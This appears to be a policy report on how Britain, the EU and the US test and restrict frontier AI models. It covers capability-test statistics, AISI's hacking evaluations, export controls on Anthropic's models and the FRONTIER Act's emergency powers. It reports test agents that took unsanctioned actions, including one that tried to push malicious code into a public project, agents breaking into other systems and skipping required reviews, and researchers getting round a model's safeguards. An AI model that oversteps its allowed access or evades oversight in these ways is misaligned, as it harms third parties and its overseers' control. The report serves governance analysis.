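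Some sensible research choices would also be hard to defend in court. To compare models over time, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task and uses simple software to connect it to its tools. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Its estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it has timed few human experts on those. These weaknesses matter little when AISI is briefing ministers on trends. But a company facing a ban could argue that six tasks were too few, and someone harmed by an approved model could argue that the token limit had led AISI to underestimate the danger.

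*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same complaint about tests of AI agents in general. It accepts that these tests provide "directional signal" but argues that researchers overstate their precision. It also cites an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions, none of which covered the abilities most relevant to losing control of AI, such as evading human oversight. AISI writes some of its own tests for these abilities, but a private verifier that relied on published benchmarks would have none to use.

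The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act says little about what such an evaluation should contain. If the Commission fined a company for inadequate testing, the two sides could disagree about what the state of the art was, and a court would have to decide.

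### Four successes in twenty runs

A law might let a regulator act against any model that can take over a simulated hospital network. If AISI runs the test 20 times and the model succeeds four times, its measured success rate is 20 percent. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over many thousands of runs, could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, is from about 6 percent to 44 percent.

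Even if 20 attempts to get a harmful answer all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, which would be useful to a criminal who can try as often as he likes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts has a 73 percent chance of getting through a well-known set of 313 test questions without giving one. Testers would need almost 3,000 questions to bring that chance below 5 percent.

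The regulator must also decide how many successes should trigger an alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that AISI tests 100 models. Ninety are acceptable, with a true success rate of 5 percent, and ten are dangerous, with a rate of 25 percent. A false alarm delays an acceptable model and costs £100 million. A missed danger causes £1 billion of damage on average.

| | Alarm at 2 successes in 20 | Alarm at 5 successes in 20 |
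|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging an acceptable model | 26% | 0.3% |
| Chance of missing a dangerous model | 2% | 41% |
| Expected cost of false alarms | £2.38 billion | £0.02 billion |
| Expected cost of missed dangers | £0.24 billion | £4.15 billion |
| Total | £2.62 billion | £4.17 billion |

The low cut-off delays about 24 acceptable models and misses almost no dangerous ones. The high cut-off delays almost no acceptable models but misses four of the ten dangerous ones. With these numbers, the low cut-off does less harm overall if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as harmful as delaying an acceptable one. Ministers would decide on acceptable risk under the Commons committee's plan, so they would have to judge how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

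Running the test more times makes the result much more reliable. With 80 runs and an alarm at 12 successes, the regulator would miss about 1 percent of the dangerous models and flag fewer than one in a thousand of the acceptable ones. The extra runs need not be expensive, since 80 runs would cost about $13,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy network. Studies with human volunteers are much harder to repeat.

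Running more tests can't reliably settle whether a model passes if its true rate is exactly at the legal limit. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of manufacturing, shows that the chance of approval in such a case approaches 50 percent as the sample grows, and finds that near-limit cases are common in practice. The law would have to specify whether uncertain results count for or against the developer.

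These calculations also assume that the test measures the right thing. If the simulated hospital is much easier to attack than a real one, 80 runs give the regulator a precise estimate of the success rate in the simulation, but that estimate overstates the risk to real hospitals.

### How quickly results date

AISI's hacking tests in 2026 show how soon a legal limit could become obsolete.

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
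|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

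AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

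If Parliament had made completing the test The Last Ones a legal limit in April, the limit would have applied to one model. A month later it would have applied to two, and soon to much of the market. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Parliament would do better to describe the danger in law and let the institute choose the test.

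The company could then dispute whether the test represented the danger, and its lawyers could point to several features of Zero Energy. A setup error let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. Other limitations may have held the model back. Better software around it, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved its results, as Help Net Security reported.

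Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He still advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice is sound whether the Astra models can break into most company networks or only a few, but the case for banning their sale would depend much more on how many they can break into.

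*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each, rather than pick the most convenient one. In the hospital example, an order to run more tests makes sense whether the model's true success rate is 6 percent or 44 percent. A permanent ban might make sense only near the top of that range.

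### What the law would have to fix

A company and a regulator could agree on a test result but disagree about which version of the model was tested. Anthropic gave AISI at least two versions of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed the test called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older one in three. That difference could be due to chance, but only the newer version completed another test, Cooling Tower. A legal finding should therefore identify the exact version of the weights tested.

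The law would also have to specify whether the institute tests the model alone or an agent with tools, and how much computing power the agent may use. Customers buy agents, and attackers can build their own. A limit on spending would stay useful longer than a limit on tokens, because a fixed budget buys more hacking as models become cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's $429. The institute should also report results with the safeguards on and off, because users can remove the safeguards if the company publishes the model's weights.

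Someone would need to rerun disputed tests. The company can't do it without seeing the test, which might help it prepare its next model. If AISI reran the test, it would be judging its own work. A foreign institute or a licensed verifier could repeat the test in confidence if AISI had kept full records. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording who carried out an evaluation, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest and what outsiders can inspect.

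Every test would have to count, including those that went badly for the company. If five successes in 20 attempts triggered the alarm, a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would have a 41 percent chance of passing. If the company could request two more tests and keep the best result, that chance would rise to 80 percent.

Finally, the Commons committee's plan would require a new assessment after material changes, so the law would have to define which changes are material. Fully testing every update would overwhelm AISI, but companies would have good reason to call most changes minor if they could decide for themselves. Parliament could list the changes companies must report, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards. AISI could then run its quick automated tests and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores had risen by more than an agreed amount, though the quick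 tests might miss something.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in 122 test runs took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, while seven models attempted the same hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traced them to 10 of the runs and found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

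AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as testers commonly did at the time. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also found that one agent had left messages and accounts that later agents used, so the runs were not independent, although the hospital calculation assumes they were.

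Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

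AISI discovered the incident, investigated it and decided what to publish. The NCSC helped AISI improve its security, and Anthropic separately analysed how its model had behaved. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, but in August the two were still deciding its scope. METR can't require AISI to change anything. It has also disclosed two security incidents of its own, although it believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either (METR, 2026).

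AISI's candour was impressive, but the public should not have to depend on it. The Commons committee's proposed duty to report incidents would apply to developers, and Parliament could extend it to anyone who tests a frontier model, including the government. AISI would have to send its reports to another body. If AISI were part of the regulator, that body would have to be an investigator outside the regulator, for the same reason that aviation regulators do not investigate crashes.

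Liability for a test that goes wrong is unsettled. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, argues in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI was responsible for the test it ran, even though other organisations had built the models. He thinks the owner of an agent should answer for what it does, much as parents answer for small children. He also notes that the test took place the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and suspects that AISI regrets not changing its methods at once.

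Criminal law fits such cases badly. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the offence of unauthorised access only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the OpenAI case, found that nobody has tested how this applies to the operator of an autonomous agent. A victim who sued would face fewer difficulties, because courts already know how to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care. The firm expects any dispute to centre on the records of which safeguards were in place and why. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate claim, because GitHub, the platform the agents used, confirmed that they broke its terms.

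If a British law on access requires developers to hand over models without their safeguards, it should also make the government liable for what those models do during testing. Otherwise developers could reasonably object to handing them over.

### Waiting for better science or starting with lighter duties

Some people conclude from this that governments should wait. A regulator that blocked a harmless model because of a badly configured test would lose the confidence of companies and courts, and might find it harder to block a dangerous one later. An early rule could also lock in a poor test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system could win approval by scoring well on a benchmark that no longer separates strong models from weak ones, and still be much riskier than its score implied. They think that until testers agree on methods, the institute should publish its findings and let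 others weigh them.

If regulators wait for the science to mature, models will keep improving in the meantime, and Zero Energy's successor may become obsolete just as quickly. Waiting also has the same effect as setting a cut-off that no model can reach. In the invented example, a regulator that never acted would miss all ten dangerous models, at a cost of £10 billion, far more than with either cut-off.

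It would be better for test results to trigger duties that cost little and are easy to reverse. Two successes in 20 runs could oblige a developer to supply the model for 80 more, explain its safeguards in writing and pay for an independent review. If a review cost £5 million, the 24 false alarms under the low cut-off would cost about £120 million, compared with almost £2.4 billion if each one delayed a release. This makes a low cut-off much easier to justify and limits the damage from a mistake in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends that policymakers supplement capability thresholds with other evidence and not treat them as complete assurance.

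Under this approach, a developer could release the model while the review was still under way, and finding a serious danger achieves nothing unless somebody can act on it. The duty would have to come with a short, fixed pause before release, or at least before the company published the weights. A regulator could defend a pause of a few weeks with evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban.

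## What happens when a model is judged too risky

Even a short delay to a model's release requires someone with the authority to order it. After a worrying test result, somebody has to make a finding and report it. An official then has to decide whether the finding meets a legal standard and, if it does, issue an order. The company also needs a way to challenge the order or get it lifted. The American government improvised most of these steps when it restricted models from two companies in June 2026.

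### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Both models went offline because of a finding by Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the finding, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model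 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and thought other public models could find the flaws it described. Its later tests supported this, as every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

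The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that was the main reason, a better test of the model would have made little difference.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. CAISI seems to have tested the model again days before it went offline, and its director received a briefing on what the model could do.

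According to Transformer, however, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to.

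### The legal basis for the June letter

Lutnick used a power to tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

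The power may not have covered the case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But his letter applied to every foreign national and did not specify which military use he feared.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer is an export. Releasing source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as one. But Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and Fable's users see its answers, not its code or weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the controls on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew them.

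Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it and negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos return for a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed his department to reopen access. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

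Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong, its evidence did little to support the shutdown. Anthropic's account is the public's only source for CAISI's opinion, because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

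Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a model. It wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and thought the June letter met none of those conditions.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Press reports named no particular flaw in the model. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

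OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect them to approve each customer. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged that the strongest version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers".

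CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

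The official was relying on the executive order of 2 June, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or preclearance for AI models. A week before that denial, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

OpenAI's case therefore involved no legal test or formal order, so the company had nothing to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models off the market. CAISI's results remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything because of them. In both cases, CAISI's work seems to have done more to end the restrictions than to start them.

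### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would also license private verifiers, would write into law the steps that officials improvised in June. Even if the bill fails, a later Congress could reuse the section.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, where "imminent" means present or impending. The power would cover development and use inside the company as well as release. An order could apply only to certain customers, uses or channels, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. That flexibility matters because Lutnick's restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown once Anthropic found it could not tell who was foreign.

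The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger was too urgent. To keep the restriction in place for longer, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding, including the facts and reasons behind it, and issue a final order. The table shows the slowest course the bill allows.

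| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the company receives it |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it, on a new finding, for up to another 90 days |

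At the hearing, the company could see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision. The company could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The order would have to state what would lead the Secretary to lift it.

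Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that leaves officials considerable room for error. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under section 8 could end without a court examining the evidence.

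The company would still have been better off than in June, because it would have received the basis for the order in writing. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill does not guarantee that anyone tests the model before the Secretary issues an order. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, and a provisional order never needs one. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

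The early warning would also depend on a developer's size. Only the few largest developers would have verifiers. After a verifier's 72-hour referral, the Secretary would have to consider issuing an order but could decide against it. Smaller developers would report serious incidents to the Under Secretary, but the bill does not require that official to pass the reports on.

Amazon's finding would probably not have justified an order under this test. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have shown that older public models gave the same help. The high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage protects companies from shutdowns based on thin evidence. But it also excludes a model that could help criminals rob thousands of small businesses, if no single attack did enough damage.

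Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an action taken any other way. This looks like a direct response to what happened in June, but a future Secretary could get around it by claiming to act for a different reason, much as Lutnick's letter cited rules on military intelligence.

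### Why Britain has no kill switch

In Britain, AISI can tell the developer, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) what it has found, but nobody has the legal power to stop the model's release. In September 2026 Mondaq reported that the government had rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency.

Ministers' other statements suggest two reasons: Narayan's view that Britain cannot stop models built elsewhere, and Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models. A power to switch those models off would presumably worry companies more than compulsory testing would. The Mondaq commentary argued that a switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it.

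These are good reasons to doubt that Britain could turn off a model everywhere. They are weaker reasons to reject a power to suspend a service sold to British customers, which the Commons committee wants its proposed regulator to have. Companies already offer their products in some countries and not in others, and blocking a country is easier than checking every user's citizenship. Suspension would protect people in Britain from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it would not stop an attacker in another country. It would also take the model away from British security teams that might be using it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

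In June, British customers lost access to Fable because of a letter from Washington. The British government had no part in the decision, although its institute, AISI, had helped test the safeguards before the launch. According to Transformer, the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

### Ten days before a release

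The four designs would handle the following invented case differently. A developer plans to release a model in ten days. The institute tests it on a simulated water company, and in six of 20 runs the model takes control of the pumps. The testers also get past the filters meant to stop customers from using the model this way. The developer disputes the result, pointing out that the simulated company has no staff watching for intruders and that few criminals are as skilled as the testers. It could build a better filter, but that would take three weeks.

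| Design | Who could stop the release | How fast | What they would have to show | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary institute | Only the developer | At once, if it chose to | Nothing | Release on schedule |
| Statutory institute and separate regulator, as the Commons committee proposes | The regulator | In time only with an urgent procedure | That the model breaks a limit set in advance | Challenge the evidence, then go to court |
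| Testing inside the regulator, under EU rules | The Commission | In time only with its urgent procedure | A risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act | Answer the findings, then go to the EU courts |
| Licensed verifiers, under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Within days of a referral | An imminent catastrophic risk | Request a hearing, then go to court after a final order |

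With a voluntary institute, the testers would tell the developer on the first day and brief the NCSC, which could use the ten days to warn real water companies. The developer might delay the launch or limit it to vetted customers. If a competitor was about to release a similar model, the developer might decide its existing filters were good enough.

Ministers could call the chief executive, and the institute could publish its finding, though criminals would then also know which model to try. A developer that rightly disputed the test result would have no formal way to correct a public warning. If the company were American, the US government could still intervene, and the June letter shows it could do so in an evening with very little evidence.

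A separate regulator would also receive the finding on the first day. It might give the developer three days to respond and take another two to question the testers. That would leave five days to decide, too few for an independent retest, since AISI's standard tests alone take one to two weeks. The regulator would have to either allow the release or block it on a result that the developer could credibly dispute. Parliament would need to let it order a short pause on weaker evidence than a ban requires. Any limit written in advance would also have to be clear enough to apply to a simulated water company.

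If the testers worked for the regulator, they could answer its officials' questions the same day and attack each new version of the filter as the developer built it. The EU's ordinary procedure would still be too slow, because a company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. The Commission could use its urgent procedure, but it would need signs that the developer had broken the act, and a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach. The developer could also argue that the act did not yet apply to an unreleased model, so the Commission would have a stronger legal case once the model launched.

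Under the FRONTIER Act, the finding that a model is too risky would come from the developer's verifier, or from CAISI if the developer had voluntarily shared the model. A verifier that judged the risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within three days, and a provisional order could follow well before launch.

Shutting down a city's water could seriously injure more than 50 people, so the finding might meet the bill's definition. But the verifier would have to be confident that the danger was imminent, even though the model had failed in 14 of its 20 runs and had never been tested against a human defender. If the verifier judged the danger serious but not imminent, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The developer would then have seven more days to respond, and the model could already be on sale by then.

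In all four designs the model goes on sale on the tenth day unless somebody acts to stop it, so delay and uncertainty make release more likely. Medicines regulation has the opposite default, because a medicine generally can't be sold until a regulator approves it.

As a middle position, a law could require an automatic pause after a serious finding in the last weeks before a launch. For the June controls, Anthropic trained its new classifier and CAISI tested it in less than three weeks, which suggests that a pause of roughly three or four weeks would be long enough for that kind of repair. A deeper problem, such as a model that takes dangerous actions without being asked, could take much longer to fix.

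If an AISI finding automatically triggered a pause, companies would see AISI as an enforcer, whatever the statute called it, and might share less information with it. The separate regulator could keep control if it had two days to confirm or cancel the pause.

Developers would also want compensation for mistaken orders. Section 8 would let a company regain its right to sell a model, but it would not compensate the company for sales lost because of the order. Paying compensation would make officials more careful, but it could also make them too timid to use the power, particularly in a small regulator facing a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

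### When the weights are already public

Anthropic could switch Fable off the evening it received the letter because its customers used the model over the internet and did not have copies. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its own copy but can't delete anyone else's.

Section 8 partly addresses this. An order would cover modified versions of the model, including those fine-tuned or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier would probably fall outside it. Even if the law reached that person, officials would have to find them and everyone they had shared the file with.

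The June controls had the same limit. According to Techzine, they did not cover open-weight or Chinese models, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders asked Washington to reverse the restrictions. One of the leaders, Katie Moussouris, argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's tests help explain why, since they indicate that while Fable was offline, an attacker could still have used Kimi K2.7 to produce the exploit that had caused the alarm.

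Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so weaker evidence should be enough to delay it. In another example with invented figures, a dangerous model causes £10 million of damage for each month that criminals can use it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it after two months, the damage is £20 million. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals might use the model for two years, until defences catch up, and the damage would be £240 million.

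If a pause cost the developer £5 million and prevented all this damage, it would be worth ordering for the hosted model if the chance that the model was dangerous was above 25 percent. For the published model, a chance of just over 2 percent would be enough. Publication can also have larger benefits, since researchers and small companies can use the model freely, and a regulator would have to count the loss from delaying those benefits.

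A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model as a hosted service. Officials and outside researchers would have a few weeks to find problems while the developer could still withdraw it, much as Mythos and GPT-5.6 went to small groups before wider release. But the hosted version would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers would also need the weights during that period to try fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

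None of the four designs helps much if a company with no business in Britain, Europe or the United States publishes a dangerous model. Governments then have to warn the operators of vulnerable systems and help them repair the flaws. AISI's tests of closed models give governments a few months' head start.

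## How the institute's work overlaps with other authorities

A warning from AISI that a model can take over a water company's pumps is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. In Britain, these include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water companies' own engineers. Many authorities already have some responsibility for AI, and their work can overlap in three ways.

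The institute and another authority may run the same tests on a model, so the developer has to prepare the model and brief its engineers twice. The duplication can be useful because the second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but someone has to decide which result counts if the two disagree.

Two bodies may also have power over the same company. If a chatbot leaks personal records and encourages users to harm themselves, the Information Commissioner and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could both act. One might want the company to delete its chat logs while the other wants them kept as evidence.

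Finally, one body may hold information that another needs. AISI may know that a model's safeguards fail, while a health regulator knows that hospitals are buying products built on the model. This is the most serious problem for a testing institute without legal powers, because it can protect people only by telling others what it has found.

### Britain's authorities

| Authority | Work that involves AI | Power over companies |
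|---|---|---|
| AISI, in the Cabinet Office | Tests frontier models; advises ministers and developers | None |
| NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advises on cyber defence; receives reports of attacks | None |
| Ofcom | Enforces the Online Safety Act; would also regulate data centres | Orders and fines |
| Information Commissioner | Enforces data protection law and the cyber rules for cloud services | Orders and fines |
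| Sector regulators, such as those for energy and water | Check the cyber security of essential services | Orders and fines |

The two bodies that know most about AI-assisted hacking, AISI and the NCSC, have no power over companies. They also answer to different parts of government, and the July 2026 reorganisation moved cyber security policy to a third part, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic questioned whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated after the split.

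Ministers have since added groups to coordinate work on AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, that reports to the Prime Minister. 10 Downing Street also announced that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. These groups can settle disputes between ministers, but they don't give AISI a right to see regulators' information. AISI's link with Ofcom seems to consist largely of conversations, since Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI "often speaks to" Ofcom's representatives.

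### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would change reporting requirements and update the 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to protect their computer systems. It would extend the rules to data centres and many IT service providers. According to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, 12 regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers" in their sectors and regulate them.

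According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the bill would require organisations it covers to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a report within 72 hours. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and shut down a hospital's appointment system, the hospital would report to the health sector's cyber regulator and the NCSC. If patients' records had leaked, it would also report to the Information Commissioner under data protection law. The developer would have the logs showing what the agent was trying to do, but the bill as introduced gave it no general duty to report. Nor did the bill list AISI, which might have tested the same model, as a recipient of reports.

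The government at first refused to treat AI separately in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In February 2026 a minister asked an MP to withdraw amendments on AI incidents because the bill was "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the Commons passed the bill on 16 June and the Lords examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September. By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

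Several peers used the bill to propose wider changes. Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill limited to 12 sectors left out too much of the economy. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch". Mondaq (2026) describes amendments that would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. But the Cabinet Office later told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

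On 12 October Narayan announced that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how officials could investigate AI incidents properly. The NCSC, AISI and the digital department would also plan a joint response to agents that cause serious harm. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not to the AI companies.

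A week later the government tabled a clause to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) reads the clause very differently in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and thinks ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer might come under the bill as a critical supplier. Several regulators could then each consider designating the same developer, which could create a new overlap.

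Smith worries that such rules would delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain most of its delays.

The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what this would cover, and the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Miller, chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. HelmGuard found its own AI agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems.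 Its defences stopped that attempt, so it caused no incident, and a company in the same position would report it only if it chose to.

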